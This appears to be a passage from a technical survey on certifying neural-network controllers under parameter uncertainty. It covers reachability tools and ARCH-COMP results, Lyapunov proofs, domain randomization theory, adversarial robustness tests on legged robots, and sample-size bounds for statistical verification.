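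Each dimension that is split multiplies the number of reachability calculations. CROWN-Reach verified the quadrotor in 58 minutes by dividing the initial set into 1,024 pieces. Tan and colleagues randomized ten quantities for the Minitaur, and cutting each range into four would produce about a million boxes, each with its own reachability calculation. CLIPPER is designed to split where it helps most. It can divide the set of states at an intermediate time as well as at the start, or separate the cases in which a particular neuron is on or off. In tests on two systems with a fixed number of pieces, splitting at intermediate times gave final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only at the start.

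### Proofs over unlimited time

All these calculations cover only a finite time horizon. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) proves that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a loop with a neural controller will ever reach a given set of states. This holds even when the plant only stores the network's output as its next state, because a network with three inputs and six hidden layers can execute one instruction of a simple computer program in each control period. An algorithm that always predicted whether the loop reaches its target could therefore predict whether any program halts, which is impossible. A method can still prove some controllers safe for all time if it may give no answer for others.

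The Lyapunov functions introduced in the first section provide such a method. The verifier checks one inequality, that the function *V* decreases at every state in a region for every parameter value in the interval. It does not feed the result of one step into the next, so surplus does not build up over time. In the one-line plant with *b* in [0.5, 1.4], each step leaves at most 0.9 of the previous deviation, so the deviation keeps shrinking over any number of steps.

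For nonlinear plants, the inequality often holds only near the target. The proof then also needs a region that trajectories cannot leave. This region can be a *level set*, the set of all states where *V* is at most some number *ρ*. If the inequality holds throughout the level set, *V* only decreases there, so a trajectory that starts in the set stays in it.

Finding a suitable *V* is the hard part. In *Neural-NPV Control*, Niloy, Hallmark and colleagues (2026) train two networks together, one to represent *V* and one to act as the controller. In their first example, a factor between 0.2 and 1 multiplies the torque on a pendulum, as if the motor had lost up to 80% of its strength. The factor can change by at most 0.1 per second during a run, and the controller receives its current value as an input.

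The form of their *V* guarantees that it is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, so only its decrease needs checking. The decrease condition is linear in the factor's rate of change, so checking the two extreme rates covers all the rates between them. The factor itself passes through both networks, so checking only its extreme values is not enough.

Niloy and colleagues did not obtain a formal proof. Existing verifiers can check an inequality over a box of states and parameter values, but this inequality has to hold only inside the level set, which contains the states where *V* is at most *ρ* for every value of the factor. A verifier would have to handle this "for every" condition as a premise, and they say current tools do not directly support that.

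They relied on two kinds of test instead. First, they searched for violations from a million points, and about 1% broke the decrease condition by more than a small tolerance. Then they simulated a million trajectories from the level set, and all converged. Every pendulum simulation used the same slow oscillation of the factor between 0.2 and 1.

In the first test, the Lyapunov condition failed at about 10,000 of a million points, or 1%. A Lyapunov proof needs the condition to hold at every point, so a verifier able to handle the problem would have rejected this *V* with this level set. The controller may still be stable, since another function might work, but Niloy and colleagues tested it over [0.2, 1] without certifying that interval.

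### What current tools have certified

The ARCH-COMP suite is the main common test for neural controllers. Its 12 benchmarks have the following state variables and parameters.

| System | State variables | Plant parameters, each fixed at one value | Uncertain besides the initial state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | air drag | – |
| Cart with rotating weight (TORA) | 4 | coupling between weight and cart | – |
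| Unicycle model of a car | 4 | – | acceleration error of up to 0.0001 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 3, plus the last advisory | – | pilot's choice of acceleration |
| Single pendulum | 2 | mass, length, friction (zero) | – |
| Double pendulum | 4 | masses, lengths, friction (zero) | – |
| Airplane | 12 | mass, inertias | – |
| Attitude control of a rigid body | 6 | inertia coefficients | – |
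| Quadrotor | 12 | mass, inertias | – |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | mass, orbital rate | – |
| Robot navigation | 4 | – | – |
| Cart and pole | 4 | mass, length, friction, 0.02 s latency | – |

No benchmark varies a mass, a friction coefficient, an inertia or a delay. The closest case is the unicycle's tiny acceleration error, which JuliaReach encodes as an unknown constant, as an unknown mass would need to be. The collision-avoidance benchmark allows the pilot several accelerations, but the tools simplified this choice by always using the middle or the worst one.

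The next table lists result counts from two comparisons. In the 2025 competition, five tools attempted up to 23 benchmark instances, mostly in continuous time. Akinwande and colleagues used 12 instances from nine of the systems and converted them to discrete time by assuming that the rate of change stays constant during each control period. In four of these instances the requirement is false, so they counted the instance as solved if the tool computed any reachable set. The table lists these four instances separately from the certificates.

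| Tool | Competition: verified | Competition: falsified | Discrete time: certified (of 8) | Discrete time: sets for false requirements (of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPPER | – | – | 6 | 4 |
| CORA | 14 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| CROWN-Reach | 14 | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| JuliaReach | 11 | 4 | – | – |
| NNV | 9 | 6 | – | – |
| immrax | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| OvertPoly | – | – | 3 | 1 |
| OVERTVerify | – | – | 3 | 1 |

(A dash means that the tool did not take part.)

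CLIPPER solved 10 of the 12 discrete-time instances, CORA 8, immrax 7 and the other three tools 4 each. Counting only actual certificates, CLIPPER leads CORA by one instance, attitude control, which has six state variables. Both tools failed on the quadrotor and the docking spacecraft. CORA was faster on the unicycle and both navigation instances. Akinwande and colleagues think this is because the reachable set rotates as the vehicle turns, and CLIPPER has to enclose the rotated set in an axis-aligned box.

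CORA's competition count of 14 includes the cart and pole, which it verified only for an initial set with each range cut to 40% of its width. The competition report's table lists attitude control as falsified by immrax, but the report's text describes the same result as verified.

The two halves of the table also concern different models, and how a model treats time can change whether the same network meets a requirement. CORA verified the single pendulum in continuous time, but the same requirement is false in the discrete-time version. It is also false in immrax's version, where the network acts continuously instead of once every 0.05 seconds.

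The 2026 competition used the same benchmarks. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) report in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* that the four returning tools reached essentially the same verdicts as before, although JuliaReach had become much faster on several problems. The spacecraft benchmark remained unsolved. The controllers in the benchmarks have at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs.

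These results therefore show how well the tools handle uncertain initial states. They give only indirect evidence about intervals of plant parameters, because each uncertain parameter adds a state variable. With an unknown mass and three unknown inertias, the quadrotor would have 16 state variables, more than any system in the suite. Montazeri and Siami proved stability over intervals of plant parameters with a trained network in the loop, but only for a plant with three state variables and the special positive structure.

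## Does training on average performance protect against the worst case in the range?

Suppose an engineer has to choose between two policies, each scored from 0 to 1 at every parameter value. Policy A scores 1 on 97% of the training range and 0 on the rest, and policy B scores 0.9 everywhere. Domain randomization favors A because its average is higher (0.97 against 0.9), but B is the better choice under worst-case design, since its lowest score is 0.9 and A's is 0.

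A high average limits how much of the range can score poorly. If a perfect score is 1 and the average is 1 − δ, the average loss is δ. Every parameter value that scores below one half has a loss of more than one half, so such values can make up at most a fraction 2δ of the range. With an average of 0.99, that is at most 2%.

Under this bound, the failing 2% can lie anywhere in the range, including at the actual robot's parameter values. A robot's mass stays roughly the same from run to run, so if that mass is in the failing part, the robot fails on every run, not on 2% of them. The 2% is also a share of sampling probability, not of the interval's length. On the logarithmic scale that Peng and colleagues used for link masses, the heaviest 2% of draws covers 3.78 to 4 times the nominal mass, or nearly 6% of the interval.

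### From the average to a single simulator

If the range contains only *M* equally likely settings, the loss at each one is at most *M* times the average loss, because losses can't be negative. To guarantee a score of at least one half in each of 100 simulators, the average score has to be at least 0.995. Policy A's average score of 0.97 guarantees nothing for any one simulator, because a total loss of 3 is enough for three complete failures.

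In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) build a theory of domain randomization on this step. They model training as a *latent Markov decision process*. Each episode runs for *H* steps in one simulator drawn at random from a set, and the policy has to act without knowing which one. They idealize by assuming that training finds the policy with the best possible average return and that the real system is one of the simulators. They then compare this policy's return on the real system with that of the best policy for that system, and call the difference the sim-to-real gap. "Shortfall" is a clearer name here, since the difference is between two policies on one system.

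Their central lemma says that if some policy has a shortfall of at most *C* in every simulator, the policy with the best average has a shortfall of at most *MC* in any of them. The remaining work is to construct a policy with a small *C*. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, they obtain these bounds, up to constant factors:

- For *M* simulators, the shortfall is at most *D*√(*M*³*H* log(*MH*)). Here *D* is the *diameter*, a limit on the average number of steps needed to get from any state to any other.
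- If every two simulators differ clearly in at least one state and action, the shortfall grows only with the cube of log *H*.
- No policy can guarantee a shortfall below about √(*DMH*) for every set of *M* simulators.

In the first case the loss per step shrinks roughly as 1/√*H*, so over a long episode the policy does almost as well as one designed for the real system.

These results depend on memory, which lets a policy infer the parameters from how the plant responds. In the one-line plant, the policy can infer the gain from the response to one action and remove the whole deviation with the next. Chen and colleagues note that without memory the loss can grow in proportion to *H* in the worst case.

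Physical parameters usually vary continuously, so any exact value has probability zero. Chen and colleagues therefore replace the factor *M* with 1/*ν*, where *ν* is the probability of drawing a simulator within a distance *ε* of the real system, and add a term *Lε*. The constant *L* bounds how fast the policy's return changes with the parameters near the real system. The guarantee is weak if the real system lies in a rarely sampled part of the range, or if a small change in friction can make a walking robot fall.

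When the set of simulators is large, the policy with the best average can do badly in one of them, even if it has memory. In one of their examples, the first action always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives less than 0.25 in every simulator except one, where it gives 1. With 405 simulators and episodes of 100 steps, trying the second action once loses more than 0.25 in each of 404 simulators, or more than 101 in total, and gains at most 50 in the remaining one. The policy with the best average therefore never tries it, and its total reward in the remaining simulator is 50 below the best possible. If the rewards are free of noise, a policy that tries the second action once and then keeps the better one loses less than 0.5 in every simulator. The choice between these two policies is the same as the one between A and B.

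### Failures that can't be undone

The diameter assumption requires that the system can get from any state to any other in a limited average time. Chen and colleagues call this assumption natural and give the example of a mechanical arm, which can return to any position quickly. But a drone that has hit the ground can't resume its flight, and a walking robot may not be able to stand up after a fall.

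They prove that the assumption is necessary. In their example, the policy first makes an irreversible choice among *M* actions. In each simulator, a different action leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 per step forever, and the others lead to states that give no reward. Memory doesn't help because the policy learns which simulator it is in only after choosing. With ten simulators, a random choice is wrong nine times in ten, so the expected shortfall is about 0.9*H*, which grows linearly with the horizon *H*. Worst-case training would do no better, since every policy must give at least one of the ten actions a probability of 10% or less.

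Even where the assumption holds, a small shortfall in return does not guarantee safety. Suppose each safe step earns a reward of 1 and each unsafe step earns 0. A shortfall of 100 over 10,000 steps is a loss of only 1%, but it allows 100 unsafe steps, and a single unsafe step would make a certificate false.

### When an unstable plant costs infinitely much

An average can look good despite a failure partly because the reward is bounded. In *linear-quadratic control*, the plant is linear and the cost, which is the long-run average of weighted squares of the state and the action, has no upper bound. As in the infinite-horizon case in the first section, if the controller fails to stabilize any strip of the range, the exact average cost over the range is infinite. A controller with a finite exact average must therefore stabilize the whole range, except possibly a set of values with probability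 zero.

Even when the average is finite, performance can still be very poor in part of the range. If a random disturbance with variance 1 acts on the one-line plant at every step, the variance of the plant's deviation settles at 1/(1 − *m*²), where *m* = 1.2 − 1.5*b* is the multiplier from the first section. For gains spread evenly from 0.5 to 1.46, this variance averages 2.2 but reaches 50 at the upper end.

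Training programs also estimate the average from a finite sample, which may contain no failing plant. If fifty gains are drawn at random from [0.5, 1.5], there is about an 18% chance that none falls in the failing 3.3%. The sample average is then finite, although the true average is infinite.

In *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025) train a controller on a sample of plants. At each update, their algorithm skips the sampled plants that the current controller fails to stabilize, because their cost has no finite gradient. These plants therefore do not directly influence that update, although the exact objective would penalize them infinitely. The algorithm converged in their experiments, but they have no proof that it always does. In *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems*, Pasdar and Adib Yaghmaie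 (2026) instead limit each update so that all sampled plants stay stable, but this does not check the parameter values between the samples.

Fujinami and colleagues mainly study how much data three controller design methods need. In each, an engineer runs *N* experiments on an unknown linear plant, estimates its parameters by least squares, and uses the estimate to design a controller. *Certainty equivalence* treats the estimate as exact. Robust control minimizes the largest shortfall over an ellipsoid around the estimate that contains the true parameters with high probability. Domain randomization minimizes the average cost over the same ellipsoid.

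In the table, *F* measures how much one experiment reveals about the parameters, *S* measures how sensitive the controller's cost is to errors in them, and *d* is the number of parameters. *P* is a matrix that describes the optimal cost, *B* is the matrix that determines how actions affect the plant, and *r* is the radius of a region around the true plant small enough that robust control can stabilize every plant in it.

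| Method | Main term of the excess cost | Terms in the number of experiments that suffices for the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalence | trace(*SF*⁻¹)/*N* | ‖*P*‖¹⁰ |
| Domain randomization | trace(*SF*⁻¹)/*N* | ‖*P*‖¹¹ · max(‖*B*‖, 1)¹⁶ |
| Robust control | *d*‖*SF*⁻¹‖/*N* | the larger of ‖*P*‖⁴ and 1/*r*² |

(Constants and terms common to all three methods omitted.)

With plenty of data, domain randomization matches certainty equivalence, which achieves the best possible rate. The bound for robust control is at least as large, though Fujinami and colleagues have not proved the difference is unavoidable. With little data, robust control has the better guarantee, because 1/*r*² is often far smaller than ‖*P*‖¹⁰.

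They illustrate this with the plant next *x* = 1.05*x* + *u* + noise and a cost that heavily penalizes actions. If the engineer estimates the factor 1.05 as 1.01, certainty equivalence yields *u* = −0.0424*x*. The deviation then grows because each step multiplies it by 1.0076. Robust control finds a stabilizing controller for any uncertainty set within [0.3, 1.8] that contains the true value. Exact domain randomization over an interval around 1.05 would also have to stabilize this plant, because a controller that failed to do so would have infinite cost at every larger factor in the interval as well.

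Fujinami and colleagues could not prove in general that domain randomization has an advantage when data is scarce. They could not rule out that the controller has a very high cost near the true plant but does well elsewhere, which a good average would allow. In 500 simulated repetitions on a plant with three state variables, both domain randomization and robust control stabilized the plant with fewer experiments than certainty equivalence. With more experiments, domain randomization then improved faster than robust control.

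### Safety budgets that hold only in simulation

Some training methods score unsafe behavior separately from reward and search for the policy with the highest return whose expected total score for unsafe behavior stays within a limit. With domain randomization, the limit usually applies to the average over simulators, so a policy that scores zero in half of them and twice the limit in the other half satisfies it.

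A policy can also exceed its cost budget because the real system lies just outside the simulated set. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives a counterexample with two actions, each of which leads either to a state with a reward and a cost at every later step or to a state with neither. In one version, the first action has a 51% chance of reaching the costly state in the simulators, and the second has a 50% chance. The budget allows a chance of at most 51%. Domain randomization picks the first action, which earns more and is just within the budget. In the real system both probabilities are one percentage point higher, so only the second action meets the budget. The same construction works for an arbitrarily small mismatch.

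All the simulators in this example are identical, so a policy trained for the worst one would also choose the first action. Averaging is therefore not the cause of the problem. A safety margin that allows for systems outside the set would help.

*SPiDR* adds such a margin. At each training step, several randomized simulators predict the next state, and the method adds a penalty to the cost in proportion to their disagreement. This discourages the policy from relying on situations where the outcome depends strongly on the uncertain parameters. The paper's theorem guarantees that the real system stays within the budget if the penalty is at least as large as the effect of the mismatch. Simulations alone can't confirm this condition, because if all the simulators made the same wrong prediction, there would be no disagreement to penalize. The analysis assumes this case does not occur.

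As and colleagues tested the method on a remote-controlled race car, with five real trials per policy, and on a Unitree Go1 quadruped, with ten per policy. On both machines, policies trained with ordinary domain randomization stayed within the budget in simulation but clearly exceeded it in reality. The penalized policies stayed within it in both settings.

### Failures inside the training range

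The experiments so far do not show whether randomized policies fail at parameter values used in training. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, tested this on three simulated robots. For the Half-Cheetah, a two-legged runner that moves in a vertical plane, they scaled friction by 0.1 to 0.9 and torso mass by 0.5 to 1.5. They ran training ten times per method and tested the resulting policies over the same ranges.

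The randomized policies did well at low friction and badly elsewhere, earning an average return of 3,864, compared with 5,659 for policies trained without randomization. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that optimizing an average encouraged this specialization. That can't be the whole explanation, because a training algorithm that had found the best average would have scored at least as high as the policies trained without randomization. The researchers therefore attribute the result partly to difficulties in optimization. When they changed the friction range to 0.5–1.5, the randomized policies became the most robust of all. The original ranges had already worked well on the other two robots, where randomization raised the average return from 1,182 to 2,662 on the one-legged Hopper and from 6,336 to 6,743 on the four-legged Ant.

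Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees*, measured safety directly. They trained policies for five simulated tasks, five times per method, and tested them under altered physical conditions. A policy met the constraint if it violated a safety condition on an average of no more than 100 steps per 1,000-step episode. The paper's method alters the recorded next states by about 2%, in whichever direction looks worst, before the algorithm learns from them, and leaves the training simulator unchanged. The adversarial methods let a second network take over the robot's actions at random moments and try to cause more safety violations.

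| Training method | Test cases that met the constraint | Reward (standard = 1) | Cost (standard = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard safe reinforcement learning | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Domain randomization | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| Domain randomization of a different parameter | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Altered next states | 87% | 1.06 | 0.34 |
| Adversary, 5% of steps | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |
| Adversary, 10% of steps | 88% | 0.95 | 0.28 |

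Domain randomization had the highest reward and a middling safety record, as expected from an objective that averages performance. But its training covered half of the test conditions, so some of the 24% of failures may come from conditions outside its range. Randomizing the wrong parameter removed almost all of the benefit.

### Forces that change over time

In the experiments with altered masses and frictions, the parameters stay fixed during an episode, so an engineer can look for values that make the policy fail by testing them one after another, at least if there are only a few parameters. A pushing force can change at every moment, and a policy that withstands every constant push may still fall under a particular sequence of pushes.

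The one-line plant has this property when the gain is 1.4, which makes the multiplier −0.9, and each step adds a push of at most 0.1. A constant push of 0.1 causes a deviation of only 0.053. Independent random pushes between −0.1 and 0.1 typically cause deviations of about 0.13. But if a push of 0.1 changes sign at every step, in time with the plant's own oscillation, the deviation approaches 1.

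Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, searched for such sequences on the quadruped robot ANYmal. They trained a second network, the adversary, to make a simulated robot fall. In the first experiment, the adversary could push the robot's body with up to 100 newtons along each horizontal axis. Four standard tests with constant, random or maximal pushes caused no falls in 1,000 trials, while the adversary made the robot fall every time under the same force limit.

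They also attacked a controller that the winning team had used in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an underground robotics competition. The adversary could send misleading speed and turning commands and shift the robot's orientation estimate by up to 3 degrees. It toppled the robot both in simulation and on the real machine, but could do neither when the orientation errors were limited to 2 degrees. Ordinary estimation errors on a flat indoor floor reached almost 3 degrees, so the size of the errors was realistic, although the adversary timed them to cause harm. In simulation, no single kind of attack (commands, orientation errors or pushes on the feet) worked within the limits, but any two together did.

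Domain randomization offered partial protection. Shi and colleagues trained another policy with random pushes of up to 100 newtons that changed five times a second. It withstood stronger attacks than a policy trained without the pushes, but an adversary with the same force limit still made it fall. Random pushes mostly cancel out, and training is unlikely to include the rare sequence of pushes that together cause a fall.

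A certificate covers sequences of pushes only if its model includes them, so a proof for an interval of masses alone does not cover them. If the model treats the push as a bounded disturbance that can change at every step, the proof covers every sequence of pushes within that bound.

### Training for the worst case

One remedy is EPOpt, which Vinitsky and colleagues describe. It still samples parameter values at random, but it optimizes the policy's average performance over only the small percentage of values where the policy does worst. Averaged over the worst 10% of the range, policy A scores 0.7 and policy B scores 0.9, so B is better. Over the worst half, A scores 0.94 and is again the better policy. The preference changes at 30%, so the engineer's choice of percentage determines how much average performance to give up for protection against rare failures.

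Another remedy is to train the policy against a learned adversary, though the policy's robustness then depends on how well the adversary finds weaknesses. Vinitsky and colleagues let an adversary add its own actions to the policy's. Policies trained against one adversary did well against that one but badly against adversaries from other training runs. Policies trained against three at once did well against all of them. On the Half-Cheetah, training against five adversaries gave an average return of 6,323, compared with 5,593 for one. Adversarial training is aimed at worst-case robustness but doesn't prove it, because a stronger adversary may exist.

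The usual objection to worst-case methods is that they make a controller too cautious, which Pasdar and Adib Yaghmaie give as a drawback of robust control. In the experiments by Queeney and colleagues, the stronger adversary raised the share of safe test cases from 82% to 88% but reduced the reward below that of standard training. The problem is most extreme when the range contains infeasible values, as in the lava world of Lanier and colleagues.

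Protecting a controller against a specific weakness can reduce its average performance only slightly. Shi and colleagues retrained the competition controller with their adversary in 5% of the simulated cases, and warn that a large share could make the robot over-conservative. New adversaries failed to topple the retrained controller, even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees. Its error in following speed commands changed by at most 0.008 meters per second on average across four kinds of terrain. On the race car in *SPiDR*, the more cautious policy even earned a higher reward than the one trained with ordinary randomization, which drove faster and often overshot the target.

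## What do random tests that all pass prove?

After training, an engineer can run the policy in simulators drawn at random from a range and count the failures. If there are none, *statistical verification* can use these runs to bound the *violation probability*. *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems* (Alamo, Tempo and colleagues, 2013) defines this as the chance that a randomly drawn value of the uncertainty breaks the specification.

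The bound takes only a few lines. If the violation probability is *p*, one draw passes with probability 1 − *p*, and *N* independent draws all pass with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. If *p* is larger than some limit *ε*, this is less than (1 − *ε*)^*N*. The engineer therefore picks *N* so that

(1 − *ε*)^*N* ≤ *δ*, or equivalently *N* ≥ ln(1/*δ*) / ln(1/(1 − *ε*)).

If all *N* draws pass, the engineer can state with confidence 1 − *δ* that the violation probability is at most *ε*. For *ε* = *δ* = 1%, this takes 459 draws. Reducing *ε* to 0.1% takes about ten times as many (4,603), but reducing *δ* to 0.01% only about doubles the number (917). *Order Statistics and Probabilistic Robust Control* (Chen and Zhou, 1998) shows that such bounds hold even when the measured quantity jumps from one value to another.

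The number of runs needed for the statistical bound does not depend on the number of randomized parameters or the size of the network, because each run yields only a pass or a fail. For the Minitaur's ten ranges, 459 simulations are enough, while cutting each range into four pieces for a reachability tool gave about a million boxes.

The confidence level describes how reliably the test procedure detects bad policies. A policy with a violation probability above 1% passes all 459 draws in fewer than 1% of tests. For the one-line plant with *u* = −1.5*x* and gains from [0.5, 1.5], the policy fails on 3.3% of the range. A test with 50 draws misses that region 18% of the time, but one with 459 draws misses it only about once in six million. Smaller failing regions are harder to detect. The policy *u* = −1.468*x* fails only for gains above 1.4986, or 0.14% of the range, and passes 459 draws in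 53% of tests. The conclusion that its violation probability is at most 1% is then correct, but a robot with a gain of 1.499 is still unstable every time it runs.

If some draws fail, the engineer can still bound the violation probability with a larger sample. Alamo and colleagues prove that up to *m* failures are acceptable if

*N* ≥ (*m* + ln(1/*δ*) + √(2*m* ln(1/*δ*))) / *ε*.

With *ε* = *δ* = 1%, 865 draws suffice if one fails, and 1,640 suffice if five fail. Estimating the violation probability to within one percentage point, whatever its value, takes 26,492 draws by the Chernoff bound.

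A pass is weaker evidence when an engineer runs many tests. Suppose an engineer tests 100 different policies, each with a violation probability just above 1%, on 459 fresh draws each. The chance that at least one passes is about 63%. Alamo and colleagues study procedures that alternate between testing and correcting a design, using a slightly larger test sample in each round to keep the overall error below *δ*. One way is to make the error allowed in the *k*-th test proportional to 1/*k*². For an overall *δ* of 1%, the first test then needs 508 draws, the tenth 966 and the hundredth 1,425.

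### The choice of distribution

A violation probability depends on the distribution used for sampling, and can change completely when that distribution changes. *Worst-Case Properties of the Uniform Distribution and Randomized Algorithms for Robustness Analysis* (Bai, Tempo and Fu, 1998) points out that the probability is 0 if the distribution never samples the failing set and 1 if it samples only that set. In the one-line plant, the failure rate rises from 3.3% to 33.3% if a supplier delivers a batch of motors with gains spread evenly between 1.4 and 1.5.

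The test result holds for the new batch only in a weaker form. If the new distribution is nowhere more than *c* times as dense as the old one, the violation probability can grow at most *c*-fold. The new batch's distribution is ten times as dense between 1.4 and 1.5, and the failure rate grew tenfold. For a single robot with one fixed gain, no finite *c* exists.

Engineers often know bounds on a parameter but not its distribution. *The Uniform Distribution* (Barmish and Lagoa, 1997) gives a reason to sample uniformly in this case. It assumes that the parameters vary independently, that deviations above and below the nominal value are equally likely, and that larger deviations are never more likely than smaller ones. If the set of passing values is also convex and symmetric about the nominal point, the uniform distribution gives the lowest probability of passing among all distributions that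 meet these assumptions. A lower bound on that probability obtained with uniform draws therefore holds for all of them.

With one parameter, the reason is that any distribution of this kind is a mixture of uniform distributions on intervals centered on the nominal value. In the one-line plant, such an interval around *b* = 1 contains no failures until its half-width exceeds 0.467, and the failing share grows to 3.3% at a half-width of 0.5. No mixture can therefore have a failure rate above 3.3%. The passing set here is not symmetric, but a later result covers it. Lagoa and Barmish (2002), in *Distributionally Robust Monte Carlo Simulation*, explain that the uniform distribution is still the worst case if, for every passing point, the whole box between it and the nominal point also passes.

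When failures lie close to the nominal value, uniform sampling of the whole range can underestimate the probability of failure. If a policy failed only for gains between 1.1 and 1.2, it would fail on 10% of uniform draws from [0.5, 1.5] but 25% of uniform draws from [0.8, 1.2]. Lagoa and Barmish give a real example of an amplifier circuit with two uncertain capacitors and a limit on its output voltage. The circuit meets the limit with probability 0.69 under uniform sampling of the full ranges, but only 0.49 under uniform sampling of a smaller box. They prove that the worst distribution in the class is always uniform on some centered box. For the circuit, they found this box by searching over two widths, but they call the same search intractable for many parameters.

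The assumptions are often doubtful for robots. A payload only adds mass, and a sagging battery only lowers the actuator gain, so deviations are not equally likely in both directions. A heavier link usually has more inertia, so mass and inertia are not independent. The batch of motors with gains above 1.4 also falls outside the class.

Bai and colleagues defend the uniform distribution without these assumptions, using two worst-case criteria. If the failing set is known to fill 3% of the parameter box but its location is unknown, the uniform distribution gives it a probability of 3% wherever it lies. Any other distribution gives some sets of that size a higher probability and others a lower one. Across all possible locations, the uniform distribution therefore has the highest minimum probability of failure and the lowest maximum. But as Bai and colleagues acknowledge, the same argument holds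 for whatever distribution defines "size", so the criteria give no reason to prefer an ordinary scale to the logarithmic one that Peng and colleagues used for link masses.

Their other criterion is that the worst sampled result be close to the true worst, assuming that performance changes with the parameters at no more than a known rate. Uniform sampling needs the fewest draws to guarantee this for every such performance function, because any other distribution samples some region more thinly, and the worst value may lie there. But even this number grows exponentially with the number of parameters. The formula that gave 459 avoids such growth only because it bounds how many values are worse than the worst sampled one, not how much worse they are.

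### Accepting a small risk

Some control theorists have argued that a small known risk is better than a worst-case guarantee. One reason is that many exact worst-case problems in robust control are *NP-hard*, which means that no known algorithm solves every instance quickly as the number of parameters grows. Another is that worst-case margins can be very cautious. Lagoa and Barmish picture the failing set as a few thin icicles that reach into the parameter box from its sides. A worst-case margin ends where it meets the first icicle, even if almost all the space beyond is safe.

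One example is a polynomial with twelve uncertain coefficients, whose roots determine whether a control loop is stable. Kharitonov's theorem proves stability if no coefficient deviates from its nominal value by more than about 0.021. When the limit was raised to 0.03, over 40% larger, 99.95% of 100,000 uniform random draws were still stable.

Lagoa and Barmish combined sampling with proof to extend the result to other distributions. They counted a draw as a pass only if Kharitonov's theorem proved stability for the whole box between that draw and the nominal point. 99.94% of draws passed this stricter test, so the estimated risk is at most about 0.06% for every distribution in their class.

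How much the parameter interval can widen when some risk of failure is accepted depends on the shape of the failing set. In the one-line plant, the largest safe interval centered on 1 has a half-width of 0.467. If 1% of the interval may fail, the half-width grows only to 0.476, because with a single parameter the failures form one block at one end of the interval.

An example by Bai and colleagues shows that random tests can all pass even when there are failures close to the nominal point. They took a polynomial with four parameters, each between −0.5 and 0.5, and tested 4,603 uniform draws. All were stable, so with 99% confidence at most 0.1% of the box is unstable. But a box of ±0.01, which is 6.25 million times smaller in volume, already reaches the edge of stability. When the first parameter equals 0.01, the polynomial has a root at zero and is no longer stable, whatever the other three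 are. These points form a slice with no thickness, so a random draw has probability zero of hitting it. The largest real part of any root in the tests was −0.000004, which was a hint of the problem because stability requires it to be below zero.

Chen, Aravena and Zhou (2007) make the stronger claim in *Risk Analysis in Robust Control* that a worst-case design can be riskier in practice. The designer must choose a box of parameter values, and the real plant may lie outside it. They compare two controllers for a plant with uncertain parameters *p* and *q*. Controller A stabilizes every plant in a box where *p* goes up to 7, while controller B fails in 0.02% of that box, so A looks safer.

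They then suppose that both parameters follow normal distributions, which put 9% of plants outside the box. Controller A fails whenever *p* exceeds 10, not far beyond the edge of the box, and that alone makes it fail on 2.3% of plants. Controller B fails only when *p* ≥ 2*q*, which is true of 0.02% of plants. Controller A, the worst-case design, is therefore 112 times as likely to fail as B. In a second case, with a box that covers 99% of plants, the ratio is about 22,000.

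The calculation is correct, but it mainly shows the danger of choosing the box badly. Random draws from the same box would also have favored A, since A passes all of them. B comes out ahead only because the calculation uses a distribution that extends beyond the box, and an engineer who knew that distribution would not have accepted a deployment set that leaves out 9% of plants. The argument still shows that a certificate doesn't establish how a controller behaves just outside the certified box.

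In *Sample Reuse Techniques of Randomized Algorithms for Control under Uncertainty* (2018), the same three researchers warn against replacing a worst-case margin with a single probabilistic one, such as the largest box in which 99.5% of values pass. A controller with a larger margin may deteriorate quickly beyond it, while one with a smaller margin may keep a high pass rate over a much wider range. They recommend estimating the pass rate for a series of growing boxes. Draws from a larger box that fall in a smaller one can be reused for the smaller box, which limits the computation needed.

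They also propose sampling only where a proof is missing. In the one-line plant, the certified interval [0.5, 1.4] covers 90% of the training range, so the engineer can put all 459 draws between 1.4 and 1.5. About a third of them would fail and reveal the problem. If they had all passed, the engineer could have bounded the violation probability at 1% within that last tenth, or 0.1% over the whole range. Without the proof, the 0.1% bound would take 4,603 draws.

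Recent research on probabilistic robustness still needs a probability distribution for the uncertain parameters. In *Probabilistic Robustness in the Gap Metric*, Renganathan (2025) measures how far a randomly perturbed plant is from the nominal one and bounds the probability that this distance exceeds what the controller can tolerate. To simplify the analysis, Renganathan assumes that the uncertain parameters are normally distributed.

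### When samples amount to a proof

A finite number of tests can prove a property for every value in an interval if the engineer also knows how fast the result can change between tests. In the one-line plant, let the safety margin be 1 − |1.2 − 1.5*b*|, so that the loop is stable when the margin is positive. When *b* changes, the margin changes by at most 1.5 times as much, and this limit of 1.5 is called a *Lipschitz constant*.

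Eight evenly spaced test gains from 0.5 to 1.4, including both ends, are 0.129 apart. Every gain in the interval is therefore within 0.0643 of a tested one, and its margin is at most 0.0964 lower than the tested gain's. The smallest margin among the eight is 0.1, at *b* = 1.4, so the margin is positive throughout the interval and the eight tests prove stability for every gain in it.

This rule applies the smallest margin everywhere, so it can require more tests than necessary. At the midpoint, *b* = 0.95, the margin is 0.775 and can fall by at most 0.675 on the way to either end, so one test is enough for this very simple plant. With the even grid, the number of tests rises as the upper end of the interval approaches the true limit of 1.467. For [0.5, 1.46], the smallest margin is only 0.01, and the rule needs 74 points.

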